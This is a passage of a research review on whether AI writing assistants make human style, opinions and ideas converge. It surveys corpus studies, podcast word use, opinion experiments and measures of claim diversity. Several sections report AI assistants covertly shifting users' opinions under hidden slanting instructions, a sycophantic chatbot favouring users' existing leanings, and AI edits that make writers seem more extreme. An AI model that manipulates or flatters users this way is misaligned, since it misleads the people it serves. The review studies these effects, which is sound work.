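Two studies report that writing has not become homogenized, but they mainly measured variety within texts, which can increase even as different writers' texts become more alike. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words from the list by Kobak and colleagues rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text. Of the study's three measures of lexical diversity, MTLD rose from 214 to 255 and the other two barely changed.

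Fitterer and colleagues defined homogenization as a fall in lexical diversity, and by that definition they found none. However, they suspect their measures are unsuited to detecting a loss of diversity across a large collection. The two sets of articles are still available for a better test, such as measuring the average distance in function words between articles from the same country in each year.

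*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The 2024 papers were the first that could have been written with ChatGPT, because their submission deadline was in September 2023. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, MTLD, a measure of vocabulary diversity, rose by 18.9%, and sentence length within papers varied as much as before. Kosch and colleagues present these results as contradicting Sourati and colleagues' finding that diversity has fallen.

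Both findings can be true. In Sourati and colleagues' data, average scores on the complexity features rose after ChatGPT while the variance between texts fell. Kosch and colleagues could check whether the same happened at CHI by reporting how much MTLD varies between papers in each year.

One of their measures does compare papers with one another. They drew 25 papers from each year, cut them to 2,000 words and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020. It was 0.42% in 2021, reached 0.45% in 2025 and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise is small, and it began with papers submitted more than two years before ChatGPT existed.

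This is fair evidence against a large increase in shared phrasing. But the measure counts a phrase once, however many papers contain it, so the result would stay the same if "plays a crucial role in" spread from two of the 25 papers to 20. An assistant that spreads a few stock phrases widely would cause this kind of change, so counting how many papers share each phrase would be a better test.

In an earlier version of the analysis, the software extracted the publisher's permission notice from the first page of papers along with their text. The notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 but in only 6% of all papers from 2019. The most common shared phrases therefore came from this notice, and they produced a false fall in shared phrasing over the last three years. Researchers should read the shared phrases behind such a result before interpreting it.

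Kosch and colleagues also ranked the recent change against 37 earlier three-year shifts in the conference's history, a comparison the variance study lacks. Average word length and lexical density, among other measures, changed more than in any earlier shift. A classifier using only function words distinguished 2021–2023 papers from 2024–2026 papers with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for a similar split at 2014. CHI papers have clearly changed in style together, but as with the equal shift in the four-writer example, this doesn't show that their authors now write more alike.

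### New writers, new topics and new rules

A collection of texts can become more uniform without any writer changing style. Suppose a style measure has a variance of 4 among a forum's established members. Newcomers with the same average but a variance of 2 join and soon write half of the posts. The total variance falls to 3, a drop of 25%.

A forum's membership can change quickly. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reanalyses comments from political forums where an earlier version of the same work had reported convergence after ChatGPT. In the groups from one conservative forum, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments. Their comments were slightly more alike than those of established members in the same month. People who commented both before and after ChatGPT showed no significant shift. The study attributes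 the reported convergence to changes in comment length, which could also have affected the complexity scores of Sourati and colleagues.

Topics and rules change too. Computational linguistics turned largely to language models in these years, and papers on the same subject share vocabulary and ways of reporting results. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year shared phrasing began to rise. It also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, so many recent authors must be new. The weakening of native-language signals in research abstracts, described earlier, began years before ChatGPT.

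Some studies of scientific writing control for part of this. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares papers from the same journal and year, which removes most differences in editorial rules and some differences in topic. After 2022, papers from outside the US with signs of AI assistance moved closer to US scientific English than similar papers without such signs. The two groups had not been diverging in this way before. This is better evidence of convergence than a simple comparison of years, but the embedding used to measure similarity also reflects content, and papers in the same journal can still differ in topic. The study also measures distance to one national style rather than the spread among all writers.

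The best way to account for changes in who is writing is a panel, which follows the same authors over time. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses one to estimate the share of AI-generated sentences in scientific papers. After ChatGPT's release, that share rose by 6.6 percentage points in papers by the same first authors, though the rise was 2 points smaller in English-speaking countries. New contributors therefore can't explain the whole rise in AI text. But the study doesn't measure whether these authors came to write more like one another.

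A panel study of authors would need several texts by each author from before and after November 2022. Single-author papers would be best, because otherwise a co-author may have written the text or used the assistant. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) applies this restriction in one of its checks, but notes that it creates another problem, since AI may affect who publishes alone.

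The researcher would cut the texts to equal lengths and use function words to measure the spread of the authors' average styles in each period, on a scale set from the earlier texts. Authors' styles may also grow more alike as they learn the conventions of their field, so the researcher would follow a second group over an equally long period that ended before ChatGPT. If the spread fell by 5% in the earlier group and 15% in the later one, the difference of 10 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the extra convergence since ChatGPT.

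A panel would still miss part of the effect. It excludes anyone who started writing after 2022, and those people may rely on assistants most. The researcher could compare them separately with people who started writing in 2017 or 2018.

### Model-favoured words in speech

People might adopt a model's words even when they write or speak without it. Unscripted speech is a good place to look for this because speakers can't paste in a model's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they forecast its frequency using a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had tracked it before ChatGPT's release.

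In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than forecast between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use hardly changed in podcasts on all subjects combined (+9%) or in sports podcasts (−7%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common, but the change was distinguishable from chance for only 15. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis for periods that ended before ChatGPT's release.

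Similar results from academic talks are harder to interpret, because a speaker may be reading from notes that an assistant polished. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" became more common in both the abstracts and the talks at machine learning conferences.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot changes the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Because each person saw a randomly chosen word, the chatbot must have caused the difference.

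People also pick up words from human partners, but a chatbot can pass the same word to millions of people. The experiment shows only that people can keep using a word for a few minutes, which doesn't establish a permanent change in vocabulary. Still, the experiment and the podcasts together make it likely that people wrote some of the excess words in published text without AI help. If so, the 13.5% for biomedical abstracts is a lower bound on the direct or indirect influence of assistants, but only approximately a lower bound on their use.

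### Why word lists go out of date

People can also react against a model's style. By the last months of the podcast data, "delve" had fallen to 15% below the forecast in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in podcasts on all subjects. By then, many people knew the word as a sign of ChatGPT, and some speakers had probably begun to avoid it. Newer models also use it less, but that alone would explain only a return to the old level, not a fall below it. The evidence for the 35% drop is borderline (p = 0.05).

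*Machine Speech, Human Speech*, an Amsterdam master's thesis (Mezeklieva, 2026), studied deliberate avoidance of a model's style in an experiment. Participants edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human writing. Each then passed the result to the next person, who had to distinguish it from the output of a simulated model that had learned the earlier participants' tricks. Participants kept finding changes they believed made the text sound more human, but its lexical diversity fell steadily along the chain. Deliberately avoiding a model's style can therefore make a text's vocabulary less varied. Whether it also makes different writers more alike would depend on whether they all avoid the same words.

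In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. Kosch and colleagues think some of the best-known AI-typical words declined because newer models stopped producing them, rather than because authors started deleting them. Either way, a list of such words soon becomes a poor guide to AI use. Of 17 AI-typical words from an earlier study, 11 had more than doubled in CHI papers by 2024, but only six were still at double their old level in 2026.

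Researchers can use the excess-word method to find new words each year, but its formula can miss words that were already spreading in the years it projects from. For 2026, it would project from 2023 and 2024, when assistants were already in use. Suppose a word appeared in 1% of abstracts in 2022, 3% in 2023, 6% in 2024 and 9% in 2026. The formula would predict 6 + 2 × 3 = 12% and find no excess, although the word had become nine times as common since 2022. Projecting from 2021 and 2022 avoids this error, but a straight-line projection becomes less reliable the further it extends.

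## Testing whether opinions converge as well as style

The spread of model-favoured words doesn't show whether people's opinions are becoming more alike, because writers on both sides of a dispute can pick up "crucial" from the same assistant and still disagree. More careful measures of style don't show this either, because a text can reverse its stance while its function words barely change. Embeddings of meaning mostly reflect the subject, which both sides of a dispute share.

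An assistant might change the position a text takes, what its writer believes, or what readers think the writer believes, and evidence about one of these doesn't establish whether the others have changed. Suppose a woman strongly favours a new bypass, but ChatGPT makes her letter to the council noncommittal. Her belief hasn't changed, but the councillors may now think she hardly cares.

### Measuring stance and its spread

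Researchers can measure a text's stance by having people rate it, for example from 1 (entirely in favour) to 5 (entirely against). The raters shouldn't know which writers had an assistant, because they might otherwise find the slant they expect. Each text also needs several raters, because their random errors add to the variance. If AI-assisted texts are clearer, raters will make fewer errors on them, and the variance will fall even if the writers disagree as much as before.

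Researchers need a program to rate a large collection of texts, and they have to check its ratings against people's. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues had two researchers rate 500 model-written texts on a five-point scale, with a separate label for refusals. The two disagreed on only 14 texts. The team then tested 13 language models on the same texts. The best had an average F1 of 0.77 across the categories. Most of its errors confused texts that were only on one side of an issue with texts that were mostly on that side, and it almost never rated a text in favour as one against.

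To measure changes in belief, researchers have to survey participants before and after the writing task. Asking just beforehand can bias the results, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Researchers can avoid this by asking weeks earlier, among questions on other subjects. To find out whether a change lasts, they would have to ask again weeks later and have everyone write about the issue without the assistant.

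As with style, the researcher has to compare the variance of people's positions, or the gap between people who started on opposite sides, because the average can shift without opinions converging. The ends of the scale can distort this comparison. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and an assistant moves everyone up by half a point except the last, who can't go any higher. The variance falls by 18%, from 2.5 to 2.05, partly because the survey couldn't record a stronger opinion.

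### Assistants instructed to take sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of whether a writing assistant can change opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans replied to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third of them, chosen at random, wrote alone. The others were split into two groups and received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word.

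A separate group of 500 people judged the stance of each sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good. That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise from 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

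On a scale from −1 to 1, each assistant moved the average stance of the posts by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to save time, but this can't explain the whole effect.

After the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the shift in the posts. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to an answer. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but without earlier answers we can't tell whether the assistants moved opponents more than supporters,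 which would matter for convergence.

If half of a population used one of these assistants and half used the other, the population's opinions would diverge. Assuming the variance within each group stayed the same, the overall variance would rise by about 4% for the survey answers and about 25% for the posts. For opinions to converge, many people would have to use assistants that lean the same way, and people who already agreed with that leaning would have to move less than people who didn't.

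Several of the same researchers, led by Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. In the first, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some received suggestions in favour of it from GPT-3.5, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without suggestions, and their opinions shifted less. The arguments alone therefore don't seem to account for the whole shift, although people may have read the list less carefully than the suggestions.

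The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These participants selected themselves, so they may differ from the control group. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted none started out further from the assistant's position than average, which would make the measured shift smaller.

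The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted toward the position the suggestions favored, while the control group's didn't change. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

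The earlier answers also make this design better for studying convergence, because a researcher can compare how far supporters and opponents moved. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported a shift rather than convergence, and they measured it only in the short term.

In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman, one of the researchers, calls bias built into AI tools "a very plausible scenario", which is a good reason to study it. But in all three experiments, the researchers had told the model which side to take. The results show that suggestions can influence opinions, but they don't show which opinions ordinary assistants encourage.

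### What assistants write when nobody picks a side

Röttger and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on 212 political issues, using requests based on those of real users, such as "write a blog about" an issue. Each model took the same position in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, with a favourable or unfavourable position on 111 and a neutral one on 69. The models' positions were also closely similar, so using a different model would rarely have given people a different default opinion.

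Those defaults don't always favour one side. The impact of social media on society was among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral, and Jakesch and colleagues used nearly the same question. If the model influenced people writing about social media, it might draw both supporters and critics toward the middle.

GPT-4o-mini usually took the side the request specified. When asked to, it consistently wrote favourable texts on 167 issues and unfavourable ones on 197, though it often mentioned an opposing point. Its default stance should therefore matter most when writers don't specify a side.

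A trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* fits this explanation. A hundred Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to have it write any of their essay, and another 16 used it for less than 40% of the text. Among the 27 heavier users who remained, the share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among the people who wrote alone.

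This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. If the other essays were evenly divided between for and against, the variance of stance would fall by about 30%. The result therefore points to convergence in what the texts argue, and not just a shift.

But the participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 in the control group would avoid this problem, but with so few people it would probably miss the effect. In the example, if the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, about 40% of all 55 essays would be neutral. The 10-point difference from the control group would be about as large as its standard error.

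The trial also used only one question, and "it depends" is a natural answer to it. Another model, GPT-4o, coded the stance of each essay, and it might have labeled an essay neutral because it set out both sides at length, even if the essay reached a conclusion. People could check how often this happened by coding a sample without knowing who wrote each essay.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. The researchers conclude that the neutral essays don't convey what the writers thought. That's plausible, but confirming it would require asking participants for their own answers to the question before they wrote. The essay-revision experiment in the same paper offers a clearer example because the original text is available for comparison. One student concluded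 that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude's grammar edit removed the "perhaps".

### AI-written reviews and political comments

The same paper also examines peer reviews, where judgments have real consequences, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. A detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers with one human review and one AI-generated review each, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results.

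The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, a difference of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes the AI scores as a full point higher. The reviews differed more in the criteria they used. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to discuss a paper's relevance.

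These are shifts in the average review, and some of the difference in scores may be because more lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI. To test for convergence, a researcher could compare papers that received two AI-generated reviews with papers that received two human ones. If AI is making reviewers' judgments more alike, the pairs of AI-generated reviews should agree more often on scores and criteria.

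The largest study of stance in published text found that stances diverged. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while comments became less toxic. The ideological shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% on their side. It was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to, which would reinforce the views of people who mostly answer their own side.

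Wang and colleagues measured stance by matching each comment to the words and phrases that each party used in Congress in 2021. Short comments may contain few such phrases. The less active users' comments became longer, and if assistants also made them more like formal speeches, they would contain more partisan phrases even if the users' opinions hadn't changed. The researchers also had to infer AI use from features of the text, including its length. Asking people to rate the stance of a sample of comments of equal length would show whether the users' opinions had diverged.

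### Whether people's own views converge

The experiments with slanted suggestions show that beliefs can shift, but not that they converge. Two large experiments measured disagreement directly, but both used chatbot conversations instead of help with writing. They therefore show how AI advice can affect opinions but don't test the effect of AI editing.

For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals with models that had no instructions to persuade, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but their answers didn't become more alike, and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant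 (p = 0.07), so the experiment is better evidence against a large convergence than for divergence. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking to a chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with another person and how far to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions for the study, 82% thought the chatbot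 would drive people further apart.

Some of this convergence is probably desirable. The chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and people's answers become more similar as they approach the correct one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between these tasks and tasks that depend on personal preferences.

The two results may differ because people have more settled views on public policy than on an unfamiliar investment task. They also measure different things. A study should report both the gap between opposing sides and the total variance, because the gap can narrow while opinions overall become more varied. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents average 1 and −1, and each group has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. If a chatbot brings the averages to 0.9 and −0.9 but raises the variance within each group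 to 1.3, the gap narrows by 10% while the total variance rises to 2.11.

### What readers conclude about the writer

An AI assistant can change how writers appear to readers even if the writers' beliefs stay the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their own paragraph. The writers could edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

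About 10,000 readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. They also seemed more optimistic and more likely to be well educated, well paid and native speakers of English. Readers' impressions matched what the writers reported about themselves less closely when AI had helped.

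Röttger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of convergence. Readers' ratings varied significantly less for AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% reduction in variance. The study also found that AI raised the apparent confidence of the least confident-sounding writers by 18.3 points, but that of the most confident-sounding by only 2.6. Some of that difference would arise without AI, because writers who seemed unusually timid in one paragraph would tend to seem less timid in a second. The fall in the standard deviation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting writers at the extremes.

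Writers can converge on most attributes without their opinions looking more alike. If supporters and opponents of a proposal both seem more extreme, readers will think the two sides are further apart than they are. A difference in tasks may explain why heavy users in the trial wrote more neutral essays. Here the model was always given the writer's position, while people in the trial could ask for an essay on the question without stating one. A model may argue a position it is given more forcefully than the writer would, but avoid taking a side when it isn't given one.

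AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' own opinions by 1.41 points out of 100 more than the human ones did. The paragraphs argued for different sides, so this larger effect doesn't by itself make readers agree with one another.

Most writers objected to seeming more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues tried several ways to prevent it. Warning 499 writers about how AI might change their text had no reliable effect on how often they edited it or preferred the AI version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

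A third method worked better. The model wrote ten versions of each paragraph, and a program trained on the earlier readers' ratings predicted how extreme each would seem. The program then chose the version whose predicted extremity was closest to that predicted for the writer's own text, penalizing versions more for seeming too extreme than for seeming too moderate. This cut the added extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points. But the chosen paragraphs gained less in clarity and apparent confidence, which writers valued, and writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that wants its assistant to represent people's opinions more faithfully might therefore have to accept that they will like its writing less.

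## Judging what convergence means for the diversity of ideas

People worry about converging styles mainly because they expect ideas to converge too. A community's epistemic diversity is the variety of claims, methods and perspectives available in it, and losing some of that variety would matter far more than the spread of words like "crucial". Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that assistants put this diversity at risk. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

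The argument is that as writing becomes more uniform, thinking does too. Language models tend to produce common phrasing, so the texts people polish with them become alike. Differences in wording reflect differences in how people see a subject, so perspectives narrow too. People also hand more of their reasoning to models, which mostly reason in the same way. A community with fewer perspectives and fewer ways of reasoning solves fewer problems. Developers also train new models on the more uniform text, which strengthens the effect.

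There is fairly good evidence that wording becomes more alike when a model rewrites whole texts, but this doesn't establish any of the later steps.

### From wording to perspective

Sourati and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that wording carries perspective. One is that certain words go with certain traits. Extraverts, for example, write more about other people and family. These links are weak. The strongest correlations in the rewriting experiments were about 0.2, so the words accounted for about 4% of the variation in the trait. Changing the words also doesn't change the trait, so an extravert is still an extravert after an assistant cuts the references to family from her essay.

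The other kind of evidence is about framing, where word choice does carry perspective. In US Senate speeches on abortion, Democrats emphasized fairness and rights, while Republicans focused more on purity and sexual morality. An assistant that changes "unfair" to "problematic" removes a moral argument in a way that changing "but" to "however" does not. Because function words depend so little on a text's topic, convergence in them is poor evidence that perspectives have converged.

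Ideas can also converge without any change in style. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for candidates for the best film ever made, then writes the article himself. If a hundred critics did this, stylometry would find a hundred distinct styles and an AI detector would flag none of the articles, yet they might all discuss the same few films. The paper notes that critics who rely on Google's top results can converge in the same way, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

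### From the model's perspective to its users'

Much of the evidence that perspectives are narrowing comes from the models' own answers. In research that Sourati and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. This is a good reason not to substitute GPT-3.5 for a survey, but it doesn't show that people who use the model adopt its values.

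The evidence on users is mixed. People's creative work becomes somewhat more alike when they use AI, and slanted suggestions can shift their opinions. Talking to a chatbot brought people closer together in one large experiment but not in another.

The evidence on reasoning has a similar gap, as Sourati and colleagues acknowledge, because no long-term studies have tracked whether people's reasoning changes as they use models. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological type. An assistant that always sorted animals by type would offer children only one of these approaches. Models can also reason too rigidly. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the correct labels for a set of vehicles in which a few broke the general rule. Neither finding shows that people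 who use a model begin to reason like it.

### Why sharing results too early can hurt a group

The last step of the argument is that a less varied community discovers less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated one way this can happen. The simulated scientists choose between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. They learn how good the new method is only by trying it or by hearing from colleagues who have. Zollman (2007) found that, in some circumstances, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results.

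For example, suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Three doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients, and each will give it up if fewer than half of the patients she knows about recover. If the doctors share their results, they all judge by the same 30 patients, and there is a 10% chance that all three give up the better treatment. If they don't share, each has a 17% chance of giving it up, but the chance that all three do is only 0.5%. Any doctor who continues can collect more evidence and persuade the others later.

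Sharing therefore makes each doctor's judgment more accurate, but the group is more likely to lose the treatment altogether because they all make the same mistake at once. But without sharing, there is a 42% chance that at least one doctor wrongly gives up the treatment for a while. Zollman found the same kind of trade-off in his simulation, where the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

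Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. A 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because the stain it used didn't show them well. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

This kind of diversity helps only while the answer is uncertain. Once the evidence is clear, the doctors gain nothing by using different treatments. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving teamwork succeed because they keep several solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding.

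*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) objects that the benefit of restricting communication depends heavily on the simulation's settings, although temporary diversity helps across a wider range of models. Zollman now takes a similar view, concluding in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that there is no single answer even to whether more connections help or harm a group.

An assistant could cause this problem by giving every researcher the same early opinion about which methods look promising. The harm would come from the information in its answers, so it would occur even if every researcher kept a distinctive style.

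### Whether diverse groups beat able ones

Sourati and colleagues rely on an influential simulation to argue that different ways of reasoning are valuable. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, had simulated solvers search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each solver has a rule of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the rule 1, 4, 11 checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its three steps leads to one.

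In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, so the group gets stuck only at a point that none of its members can improve on. Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the random group averaged 94.53 and the group of best solvers averaged 92.56. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. With 20 solvers in each group, the random group's lead fell from about 2 points to about 1.

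However, the solvers barely differed in ability. In a typical run, the best averaged 87.3 when working alone and the worst 84.3. When even the worst solvers are nearly as good as the best, a group picked at random loses little ability. The random values also matter, because a high value at one point doesn't help predict the values nearby, which leaves little for an expert to know. In later simulations where good solutions lay close together, groups of the best solvers did better than diverse groups, though diverse groups could regain the advantage when there were more search rules to choose from.

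Hong and Page also proved that a random group of solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers, provided that the groups are the right size and the best come from a large enough pool. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by some solver, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

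Much of this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the version Hong and Page prove, a large enough pool contains many copies of the single best solver, so the "best" group consists entirely of copies. They all get stuck in the same places, which the assumptions guarantee exist. For any solution except the best, a large enough random group will almost certainly include someone who can improve on it. Hong and Page say that in a more general version the best solvers would be similar, but not necessarily identical.

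The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their arguments fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the simulations, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but concludes that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does. The models are therefore too weak a basis for Sourati and colleagues' statement that groups who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able people.

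It is still plausible that a group benefits when its members attack a problem in different ways. But Hong and Page studied only differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. Two engineers whose reports sound alike may still search for a better engine design in different ways.

### Counting the distinct claims in model answers

To find out whether ideas are converging, researchers have to measure the ideas themselves. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) measure coverage, the share of the valid answers to a question that a model gives. They asked several leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on a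 Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

Rewording Euclid's proof doesn't increase coverage, so the measure isn't affected by style. But the standard proof may be the best answer for someone who asks for only one. Kirsten and colleagues therefore also tested requests for several answers or for alternatives. These requests produced more variety, though a substantial gap remained.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims on a much larger scale. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

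D = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

Here p is one group's share of the claims. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 70% of the total and the other three for 10% each, D is 2.6, because the model repeats one claim much of the time.

A larger sample contains more rare claims, just as a longer text contains more different words. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample covered the claims the model could produce, and trimmed the samples until their estimated coverage was equal.

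Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. But GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. Letting models consult web pages made their answers more diverse. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more.

The extra claims in an answer may be false. A model that invents ten different birthplaces for a king has made ten distinct claims. Smaller models might therefore appear more diverse partly because they make more mistakes. The program also failed to group some claims that belonged together, which would make every figure too high. The comparison with web search is more useful than the absolute numbers, though web pages contain errors too.

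The study also matched claims in the models' answers to Wikipedia articles to see whose knowledge the answers reflected. For topics from five of eight countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly better than those in the local language. The local-language articles were not a significantly better match for any country. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country is therefore more likely to get the version known to English speakers.

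These studies measure what models offer people, not what people write or believe. But the same method could test whether writers whose styles converge also converge in their ideas. A researcher could give an assistant to a random half of a group of writers, count the distinct claims in each half's texts, and calculate the average Burrows's Delta between the writers in each half. If the writers with the assistant had more similar styles but made as wide a variety of claims as the others, that would cast doubt on inferring similar perspectives from similar wording.

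### AI use and the range of topics in science

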